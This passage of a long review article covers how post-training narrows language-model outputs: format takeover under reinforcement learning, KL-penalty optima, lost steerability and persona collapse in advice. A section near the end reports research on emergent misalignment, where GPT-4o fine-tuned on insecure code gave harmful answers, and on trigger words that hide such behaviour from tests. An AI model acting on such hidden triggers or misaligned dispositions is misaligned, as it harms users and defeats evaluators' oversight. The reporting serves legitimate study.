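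Asking for something unusual mostly shifted the collapse to a different answer. For "Name an unusual fruit", the 44 models in the earlier version gave 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian. Reasoning before answering also narrowed the responses. Of the 25 models whose reasoning Parikh could switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Where in training the variety disappears

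The dispute over text-davinci-002 was hard to settle because OpenAI had not published its training data or intermediate versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family that publishes both. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, which belong to three lineages from the same base model:

- **Think** went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two reasoning models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
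- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model and had a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, without the reasoning. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model gave 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics and stories. The main measure was the average distance between the embeddings of the answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each stage.

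| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed little. It lost the most, nearly 80%, on contested topics and questions that invite common misconceptions. The Instruct model started from that narrowed model, recovered some variety in its second round of fine-tuning, and then lost most of the gain in DPO. The effect of a training method thus depended on the data and on what earlier stages had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to more varied data sources. This is plausible, but further training on any new data might also have restored some variety. The two models ended with similar levels of variety, so the data seem to have affected when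 it was lost more than how much remained.

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not always cause collapse, but it was also much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think. Its rewards came from checkable answers rather than human preferences, so the result doesn't settle the original question about RLHF. Think's answers stayed just as uniform when the researchers suppressed its reasoning, so the reasoning itself did not cause the narrow answers.

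The study also has a clear example of variety in wording and variety in content moving in opposite directions. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the post-trained Think model, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The embeddings are a better guide here because every model got the same prompts, so a shared topic can't explain the drop. The drop could still reflect a more uniform style as well as more uniform plots.

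Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, where losing it does no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on one coding test. The narrowing also affected majority voting. On school mathematics, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had little room to improve.

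Supervised fine-tuning may not create the favoured answers, however. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found in controlled experiments that fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Prompting alone could make base models converge much as post-trained models do.

Parikh's tests on open models support the same conclusion. In three of them with published intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning was the largest step toward the answers that other models give. In Olmo 3.1 32B, it raised the share of answers that matched the census's top answer from 23% to 54%. Part of that increase came from the model learning to answer the question, so Parikh also compared the probabilities of about six popular answers per category. The base model already ranked the census's top answer first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged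 but raised the top answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. This fits West and Potts's finding that 7 was already the base model's most common number.

"Serendipity" is an exception to this pattern. The 32B base model never gave it in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. Later training stages reduced its share to 2%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these contained a simulated tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Model-written data like this could help explain why different companies' models give the same answers, and *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that developers have spread ChatGPT's habits by training on its output. Parikh's evidence that such data shapes models' answers is only a correlation, and two smaller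 models never gave the word at any stage of training.

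## Reinforcement learning on a known mixture of answer formats

Studies of released models can show at which stage variety disappears, but the researchers did not choose the pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) chose it themselves, training language models from scratch on datasets whose answers have recognisably different formats. They then applied reinforcement learning and tracked how often each format appeared.

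### Three formats for the same question

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Almost every training mixture contained two collections of mathematical documents, along with varying amounts of three sets of solved problems:

| Dataset | Solved problems | Source of the solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function that always has the same name and begins with a copy of the question |
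| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary prose ending in a boxed answer |

A program identified the two code formats by searching for the function name or the tags. It counted everything else as text, so the text category could include garbled answers as well as OpenMathInstruct2's prose.

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The questions don't specify an answer format, so a model that has learned all three formats could use any of them. An answer received a reward of 1 if its final number was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of format.

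They compared three algorithms:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) makes answers more probable if they score better than expected, and limits the size of each update. Most of the results come from PPO.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) compares each answer with other answers to the same question.
- **Expert iteration** samples 64 answers per question, discards wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tunes the base model on the rest. Each later round samples from the latest model but restarts the fine-tuning from the base model.

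### How one format took over

In the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets, TinyGSM's format displaced the other two within the first of ten passes over the training questions, when accuracy also rose fastest. By the end, a majority vote among 64 answers was about 5% more accurate than before reinforcement learning, but pass@64, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, had fallen slightly.

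Switching formats does not explain all of the improvement, since PPO also made a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on TinyGSM alone more accurate. That model's style became more uniform too, down to the kind of quotation mark around the copied question.

The winning format depended on the model's size and the proportions of the datasets.

| Parameters | Solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Winning format |
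|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 and 2 | Mixed formats | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 and 2 | Text least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Text |
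| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | Mixed formats | OpenMathInstruct1 |

In most runs with small models, the format that was most accurate at the start became dominant, even if it was less common. The third row is an exception, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of reinforcement learning. Overall accuracy fell as OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant and fell again late in training, ending below that of the model in the second row.

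The larger model switched to text even though TinyGSM's code format was more accurate at first. This was not a failure in the same sense, because the model ended up more accurate than the small model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems in prose, while a small one relies on simple code. The scoring program ran the code, so a model that wrote code didn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Starting accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate a format can become with training.

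The outcome also depended on the strength of the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original distribution. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the small model trained on all three datasets used only TinyGSM's format. With a coefficient of 0.01, it still favoured that format but kept some text answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, but pass@64 no longer fell. In tests on other mixtures, removing the penalty gave similar results to a coefficient of 0.001.

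Under GRPO, one format also came to dominate, but training was less stable. In one run, text seemed to be becoming the main format until the model suddenly switched to TinyGSM's format, and accuracy dropped before recovering. The higher coefficient did not preserve other formats under GRPO, possibly because this implementation applied the penalty differently. Expert iteration changed the mix of formats only slightly, but it also improved accuracy less. For a model trained on eight repetitions of TinyGSM, accuracy reached almost 60% with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

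### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and r(y) is the reward for output y. The first term is the average reward, and the second is the penalty, a reverse KL divergence. β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Many papers instead use β for the penalty coefficient, which is 1/β in the notation here, so a coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000. According to *ARMOR* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also used a coefficient of 0.001.

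The best possible distribution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = (1/β) · [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as matching a target distribution.

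Suppose a model uses format A with probability 0.4 and format B with probability 0.6, and A earns 0.1 more reward. The odds of A over B start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(0.1β). At β = 10, the multiplier is 2.72, so the odds rise to 1.81 and A's probability rises to 0.64. At β = 50, the multiplier is 148 and A's probability is 0.99.

If the two formats earn equal rewards, the multiplier is 1 for any β, so A stays at 0.4 and B at 0.6. For the shares to become equal, A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4)/β, which is about 0.04 at β = 10 and 0.0004 at β = 1,000.

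### Bayesian conditioning and a target with one peak

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as a posterior distribution, with the original model as the prior and exp(β · r) as the likelihood. In the example with formats A and B, a reward gap of 0.1 counts as evidence of 2.72 to 1 in favour of A at β = 10, and about 10⁴³ to 1 at β = 1,000.

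Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty, the optimal model would always produce a single highest-scoring output, even with unlimited exploration and a reward that perfectly captured human preferences. They argue that the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity because it turns the task into matching a distribution.

They also separate the choice of a target from whether training reaches it, since a model can lose variety either because the target is narrow or because training misses it.

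In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula for the optimum but argue that, under common settings, the optimum puts nearly all its probability in one region. Changing the training algorithm would not change this optimum. With a weak penalty, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If rewards are equal, a correct answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to the common ones, however weak the penalty.

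The argument is stronger when rewards are unequal. When they are equal, the objective preserves an existing imbalance but does not create one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the original model could produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true if collapse means the other outputs have a probability of exactly zero. But at β = 1,000, format B would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ and would never appear in practice.

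Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL penalty causes mode collapse. Li (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, presents changing the divergence as a neglected way to preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that forward KL can also produce a target with one peak. The optimum under forward KL is proportional to π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table shows the results of both formulas for the example in which A starts at 40% and earns 0.1 more reward.

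| Penalty coefficient | β | A's share, reverse KL | A's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 64% | 63% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 99% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.99% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | almost exactly 100% | 99.4% |

Forward KL leaves far more probability on B when the penalty is weak, but A still dominates. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a January 2026 paper, instead attributes the pressure toward collapse to the average-reward term, which the penalty can only counteract.

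### Why a format's accuracy can act as its reward

The example with A and B assumes each format has a fixed reward. In *Echo Chamber*, each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1, and either format can produce right and wrong answers, so the optimum is different.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with binary rewards, the optimum approaches the *filtered model* as the penalty weakens. The filtered model is the distribution produced by sampling the original model and discarding every wrong answer, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Without a penalty, the filtered model scores the same as a model that always repeats a single correct answer, since both earn a reward of 1 every time.

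Suppose TinyGSM's format starts at 28% of samples and OpenMathInstruct1's at 62%, and that, to use invented accuracies, they are right 40% and 20% of the time on each question. Correct answers in the two formats then make up 0.28 × 0.4 = 11.2% and 0.62 × 0.2 = 12.4% of all samples. Of the filtered model's answers in these two formats, 47% would use TinyGSM's and 53% OpenMathInstruct1's. With these accuracies, ideal training would not lead to the takeover in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

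But a real network may not be able to remove only the wrong answers. If it could change how often it uses each format but not how accurate each format is, each format's average accuracy would act as its reward, and the formula for A and B would apply exactly. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 1,000, TinyGSM's share would be almost exactly 100%. Real training lies between these extremes, because models also become more accurate within a format. The coefficients in *Echo Chamber* also don't translate exactly into β, because the researchers normalised the rewards.

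Dymetman makes the same general point with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the three correct outputs close to their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one output 88% of the probability. When the penalty coefficient is below about 0.06, the second model scores higher on the objective. A weaker penalty can therefore favour collapse if neither training nor the network's design allows a model that is both accurate and varied.

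This account fits the small models in which the most accurate format became dominant. It does not explain the run in which OpenMathInstruct1's format displaced a more accurate one, or the larger model's shift to text, unless the formats' accuracies changed at different speeds during training.

### How sampling can overshoot the target

Training estimates the effect of an update from a limited number of answers, so it can eliminate a format that the optimum would keep. Suppose A and B always earn equal rewards, and each update sets their shares to those among the last eight answers. If A has a share of 40%, there is a 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, chance that all eight answers use B. A then disappears for good, because training can't reward answers that the model never samples. Eventually one format takes over completely, A in 40% of runs and B in 60%, although the average share of A across runs stays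 at 40%.

Real updates are much smaller, so the drift is slower. In GRPO, the drift also largely stops when every answer to a question is correct, because no answer then scores above the group's average. The KL penalty pulls the shares only weakly back toward the optimum. Losing A entirely produces a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.0005 in reward, which the noise in a batch of answers can easily hide.

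An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows this kind of overshoot. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The optimum would keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s, but across a range of penalty coefficients, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, whereas random drift would produce both results, with 1 more often.

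The quotation marks in *Echo Chamber* may be another example. The model went from using both single and double quotes to using one kind consistently, even though both work in Python and the choice should not affect the reward. Alternatively, the kind of quote may have been associated with some other feature of correct answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise reports that algorithms such as GRPO often get stuck on a single solution once they find one that works.

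Such narrowing is not inevitable, since the RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 kept most of its base model's variety. However, that variety was measured by the distance between embeddings, which a change of format may not alter much.

### New abilities or a selection of old ones

If reinforcement learning mainly changes the proportions of existing patterns, the base model should already produce the trained model's solutions, only less often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pass@k at small and large values of k, the number of attempts.

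Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If, after training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@128 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. Their mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The trained models' solutions were also reasonably probable under the base models. Six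 reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program must pass a set of tests.

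*SAGE* (2026) explains this pattern by noting that training with a reverse KL penalty multiplies the original probabilities, so rare solutions can stay rare even when they earn a reward. This does not strictly limit what a model can learn, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. With a weak penalty, the optimum can make a correct solution common even if its original probability was one in a trillion. In practice, training would almost never sample that solution, so it could not reinforce it. Whether a solution was "already present" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed, and a user who gets only one answer may reasonably regard a large rise in the probability of a correct solution as a new ability.

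Zhao and colleagues found improvements on problems harder than those used for reinforcement learning. After PPO on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its pass@64 on American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) questions from 1983 to 2024 rose from 25% to 38%, whereas Yue and colleagues observed a decline at large k. One possible reason is that the base model used formats it handled badly in many of its 64 attempts, so switching to one good format made more of the attempts useful. With several hundred more attempts, the base model might still have caught up.

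The AIME results have two weaknesses. Questions from before 2022 may overlap with the MATH dataset, which the OpenMathInstruct problems draw on. The 90 questions from 2022 to 2024 avoid most of that overlap, but the scores on them are unreliable. For one base model, the paper lists a pass@64 of 0% in one comparison and 10% in another.

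## Neutral prompts after training toward one side

Zhao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and the loss of formats was a side effect. Developers also deliberately train models toward particular positions, such as preferring caution to risk. Such training should change the answers users get when they express no preference, and it may also make the opposite position harder to get when they ask for it.

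*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures these two effects separately. *Default collapse* is the concentration of a model's answers on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. *Steerability* is the model's ability to adopt a perspective faithfully when told to. A model can have default collapse without poor steerability, and vice versa. An assistant that suggests a meat dish to a user it knows nothing about is following a default. If it still suggests one after learning that the user is vegan, it lacks steerability.

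### Twelve runs per model

The experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 generated the questions and research students checked them. Each question offers two actions, which represent opposite poles of one of Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say, questioning leaders | Deference to hierarchy |
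| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Structure and predictability |
| Achievement | Cooperation and quality of life | Competition and success |
| Long-term orientation | Past and present commitments | Future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restraint | Freedom to enjoy life |

Both actions are reasonable, so a model that can't choose one of them on request has lost something a user might want.

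For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each pole, for twelve runs per model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They held back 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

In the neutral test, the model says which action it would take. The steering test adds a description of one pole and a strict instruction to follow it. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for both poles, so a model that ignores instructions scores 0% and one that guesses scores about 25%. In a free-text version, a judge model rates the position of each answer from 1 to 7.

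The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 on held-out questions. The last column describes a repair discussed below.

| Measure | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pole chosen on neutral prompts | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Questions with both poles recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Neutral free text (4 = balanced, 7 = trained pole) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
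| Steered free text (7 = instruction followed) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting values of 50% and 4.00 are balanced only because each dimension has one run trained toward each pole. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of at least 1,314 updates. The results for work and family were almost the same as for the training topics, so the models had learned a general preference.

The loss was much smaller in the free-text results. When told to argue for the pole that training opposed, the final models scored 5.12, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of the midpoint. The same models almost never chose that pole's action in the multiple-choice test. The average of 5.12 could come from a mixture of answers that followed the instruction and answers that didn't, or from many lukewarm ones. The researchers sampled only one free-text answer per question and instruction, so they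 couldn't compare repeated runs.

### A majority that becomes a default

Under RLHF, models chose the trained pole more often on neutral prompts when the KL penalty was weaker, as expected from the formula for the optimum. They chose it on 52% of neutral prompts at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000.

Dierking and colleagues also reversed the preferred answer on some training questions to imitate disagreement among raters. At β = 1,000, the models still chose the majority's side on 93% of neutral prompts with 25% of preferences reversed, and on 70% with 45% reversed. Much of this narrowing took place in the reward model, so the language model trained on a preference that was already more one-sided than the raters'. The reward model scored the majority's side higher on more than 90% of held-out questions with 25% reversed, and on about two-thirds with 45% reversed.

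The multiple-choice results for RLHF need some caution because the test compares only the probabilities of the answer letters A and B. Many of these models gave the two letters less than half of the total probability, and at β = 10 the letters' combined share averaged 13%. Steerability fell faster under a weaker penalty in the multiple-choice test, and in free text the models with β = 1,000 ended up more steerable (5.38) than those with β = 10 (4.31). Each setting had only one training run per pole, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

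### Models that can't and models that won't

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested perspective, or because it can tell but gives the other answer anyway. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues described a pole and asked the model which of the two actions matched it, regardless of its own preference. They counted a question as recognised if the model matched both poles correctly. Not following the instruction indicates a "won't" failure if the question was recognised and a "can't" failure if it wasn't.

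Most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition also failed. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the loss.

However, a model can be steered on questions where it fails this recognition test. Before training, Llama failed to recognise both poles on 24% of questions but failed at steering on only 12%, so it followed the instructions on at least half of the questions where recognition failed. A smaller experiment used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Training toward one group raised recognition from 13% to 33%, but steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

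The "can't" failures may also come from the two-option format. A model that had learned to pick the trained answer whenever these options appeared would fail both tests, even if it could still explain the opposing view. The free-text answers support this explanation, since the models could still argue for that view.

The repair trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, covering both poles. Steerability rose to 95% (last column of the table), while the default mostly stayed in place. Steerability was also at least 93% on the work and family questions, so the models hadn't just memorised answers. But recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so some of the gain may come from practice with that wording. The repair also had side effects. The run trained toward the short-term pole kept its default on only 35% of questions, and only 21% of the free-text answers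 from another run were valid.

### Stance-distribution matching

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose *stance-distribution matching*, in which the developer decides how often each perspective should appear on neutral prompts. Training then maximises the usual penalised reward minus an extra penalty,

(1/η) · KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the model's distribution over perspectives, q is the developer's target, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. The optimal share of a perspective s is

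p*(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

where p_R(s) is the share it would have under ordinary RLHF. The relative probabilities of answers within a perspective stay as they would be under RLHF.

Suppose two perspectives start out equally common and one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 100, ordinary RLHF would raise that perspective's share of answers to more than 99.99%. With an even target and η = 1, its share would be 52%. The researchers used these values of β and η. If the reward gap were 1 instead of 0.1, the share with the even target would be 73%, so the target limits the effect of the reward but doesn't remove it.

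The theory sets a target distribution for each prompt, but estimating a model's distribution would take many samples per prompt. The practical version instead pools the answers to all relevant prompts. One judge model selects the relevant prompts, and another places each answer on the seven-point scale. A model could meet an even target by always favouring hierarchy on half the questions and equality on the other half, although its output for each prompt would still be collapsed. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, because in deployment the balance across prompts matters more than variation between repeats of the same request.

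They tested the method in two preliminary runs, each with a reward on one dimension and a target on another:

| Rewarded pole | Probability of the rewarded pole | Dimension with a target | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and success | 43% → 97% | Power distance | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Freedom to enjoy life | 82% → 91% | Individualism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The method moved both distributions toward their targets but matched neither. The runs did not test whether it preserves steerability.

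Neither target gave any weight to a score of 4, which the judge uses for balanced or neutral answers, so both targets favoured a mixture of one-sided answers over balanced ones. On individualism, most of the improvement came from a fall in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. Some users would prefer the balanced answers.

The developer has to set a target for how often the model expresses each view, and Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose it. If 75% of people hold one view and 25% hold the other, the target could match those shares or give each view 50%, which would double the minority's share. The developer also has to choose which disagreements get a target and which judge decides which view an answer expresses.

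### One supportive persona for many kinds of problem

Commercial models also show a narrow default when users ask for personal advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared the top-rated human reply with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,280 posts from 13 Reddit communities, leaving out one post because Gemini's reply was missing. The prompt didn't tell the models which approach to take.

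A judge model scored whether each reply was comforting or challenging, and whether it helped the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision. Each reply fell into one of five personas based on these scores. Healers support constructively, Stoics challenge constructively, and Technicians give neutral practical help. Enablers comfort people without helping them think or decide, and Doomers criticise without offering a way forward.

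With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, over 90% of each model's replies were Healer replies. Two other judges gave lower figures:

| Judge | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46% | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 79% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15% | 92% | 75% | 65% |

All three judges classified the models' replies as Healer far more often than the human replies. The collapse is near-total only when GPT-5.4-nano is the judge, and its scores for realism and agency exactly matched one researcher's labels just 47% of the time.

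Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing *persona collapse*. It differs from repeatedly giving the same answer to one prompt, because the posts describe different problems that may call for different approaches. GPT-5.4-nano classified 26% of human replies about domestic violence as something other than Healer replies, compared with 93% of human replies to people whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models varied much less between these situations. The study doesn't show whether a model's approach would vary if it answered the same post many times.

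Post-training seems to strengthen this default. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of Healer replies rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 74% in the final model.

Training a model to match the distribution of human replies can restore variety but make the advice worse. When Kumar and colleagues trained the final Olmo model on human replies, the effective number of personas rose from 2.3 to more than 4. But where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the retrained models' replies took the Doomer persona. People with experience of giving advice ranked the retrained models above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

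### Harmful answers in only some runs

Narrow training can also change a default only partly. The model described earlier, which learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm humans, showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour elsewhere. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens.

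Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure answers. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, but gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time to eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

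These answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, so together they form a mixture across samples. In terms of the persona selection model, training has made a malicious character more likely but not certain. The overall rate of 20% is an average, and the chance of a harmful answer can differ between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was uneven across questions and that they could partly predict it from the model's internal response to each question before the narrow training.

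More recent rates are similar. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, sampling eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training topic. The models gave harmful answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The study also compared the probabilities of a harmful and a harmless answer in each of 50 fixed pairs. Fine-tuning shifted probability toward the harmful answer in at least 49 pairs for every model, although most of the answers the models generated were still harmless. The pairs came from the medical model's own outputs, so this result may overstate how widespread the shift was.

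As noted earlier, the wider effect does not appear if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Betley and colleagues describe other conditions that change the rate, some from their own experiments and some from later work:

- **Format.** Asking for answers as JSON or Python strings made harmful answers more common in the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. In a model trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, the rate was highest for questions laid out like the training data.
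- **Training data.** In experiments by Wang and colleagues, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure for the wider effect to appear. Further training on a small number of harmless examples reduced it, even when they came from another subject.
- **Triggers.** Researchers can train a model to give harmful answers only when a certain word appears. A test without that word would find nothing wrong.

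*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, only the versions specialised in code developed the effect after training on insecure code.

That paper counts an answer as misaligned if a judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence, and if it falls outside the training topic. These thresholds turn a graded judgement into a yes or no, so a mostly sensible answer with one piece of dangerous advice counts as either harmful or harmless, even though it is a blend. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual misalignment rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and can fail to separate misalignment from a loss of ability. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that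 models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

### When a narrow default is wanted

GPT-4o's original rate of 0% on those eight questions is also a narrow default, and it is desirable because nobody benefits from an assistant that praises tyranny in one run out of five. A narrow default is also useful when a model lacks information about the user, as long as the user can override it. It becomes a problem when reasonable users want different things and the model keeps to its default after they have said what they want.

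Neutral prompts alone can't show how steerable a model still is. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, default collapse was nearly complete at every penalty strength they tried, so the models would have looked almost the same on neutral prompts. Yet steerability stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty and fell below 25% under the weakest.

A test for lost ability therefore has to ask for the missing behaviour explicitly, in more than one format, and compare the results with the model's results before training. Repeated sampling helps distinguish a behaviour that has become rare from one that has disappeared. Failure in all of these tests, followed by slow relearning, would be strong evidence of a lost ability. The fine-tuned Llama models failed almost completely only in multiple choice and recovered after a few updates, which suggests that most of the ability was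 still there but training had made it hard to elicit.

The advice models are a less clear case. Kumar and colleagues sampled six replies per post from the final Olmo model. Of the posts that called for a constructive challenge, only 8% received one in any of the six replies. Guidance based on the human reply raised this to about 22% in a test on 77 posts. The model's internal state before replying contained enough information to identify 75% of the posts that called for a challenge, but only 5% of its replies to those posts provided one. That information may come largely from the wording of the post, because a classifier that used only the model's input embeddings was nearly as accurate overall. The model could challenge people more often than it did by default, but even with guidance it failed on most posts, so a lack of skill may be part of the problem.

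## Labels and instructions that bring back a chosen behaviour

A label or an instruction changes the posterior weights before the model writes its first word. Suppose 60% of the texts that fit a prompt are formal and 40% are casual. The label "formal" appears on 95% of the formal texts and, by mistake, on 5% of the casual ones. Adding this label to the prompt raises the formal pattern's weight from 0.60 to 0.97. If a "casual" label is also available, the user can choose between two clear distributions instead of getting one ambiguous one.

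Using the same label for every run reduces variety, because nearly every run labelled "formal" produces formal output. Different runs need different labels to bring back both patterns. The user can choose the labels, a program can assign them, or the model can write them itself.

### Tags that the model writes before its answer

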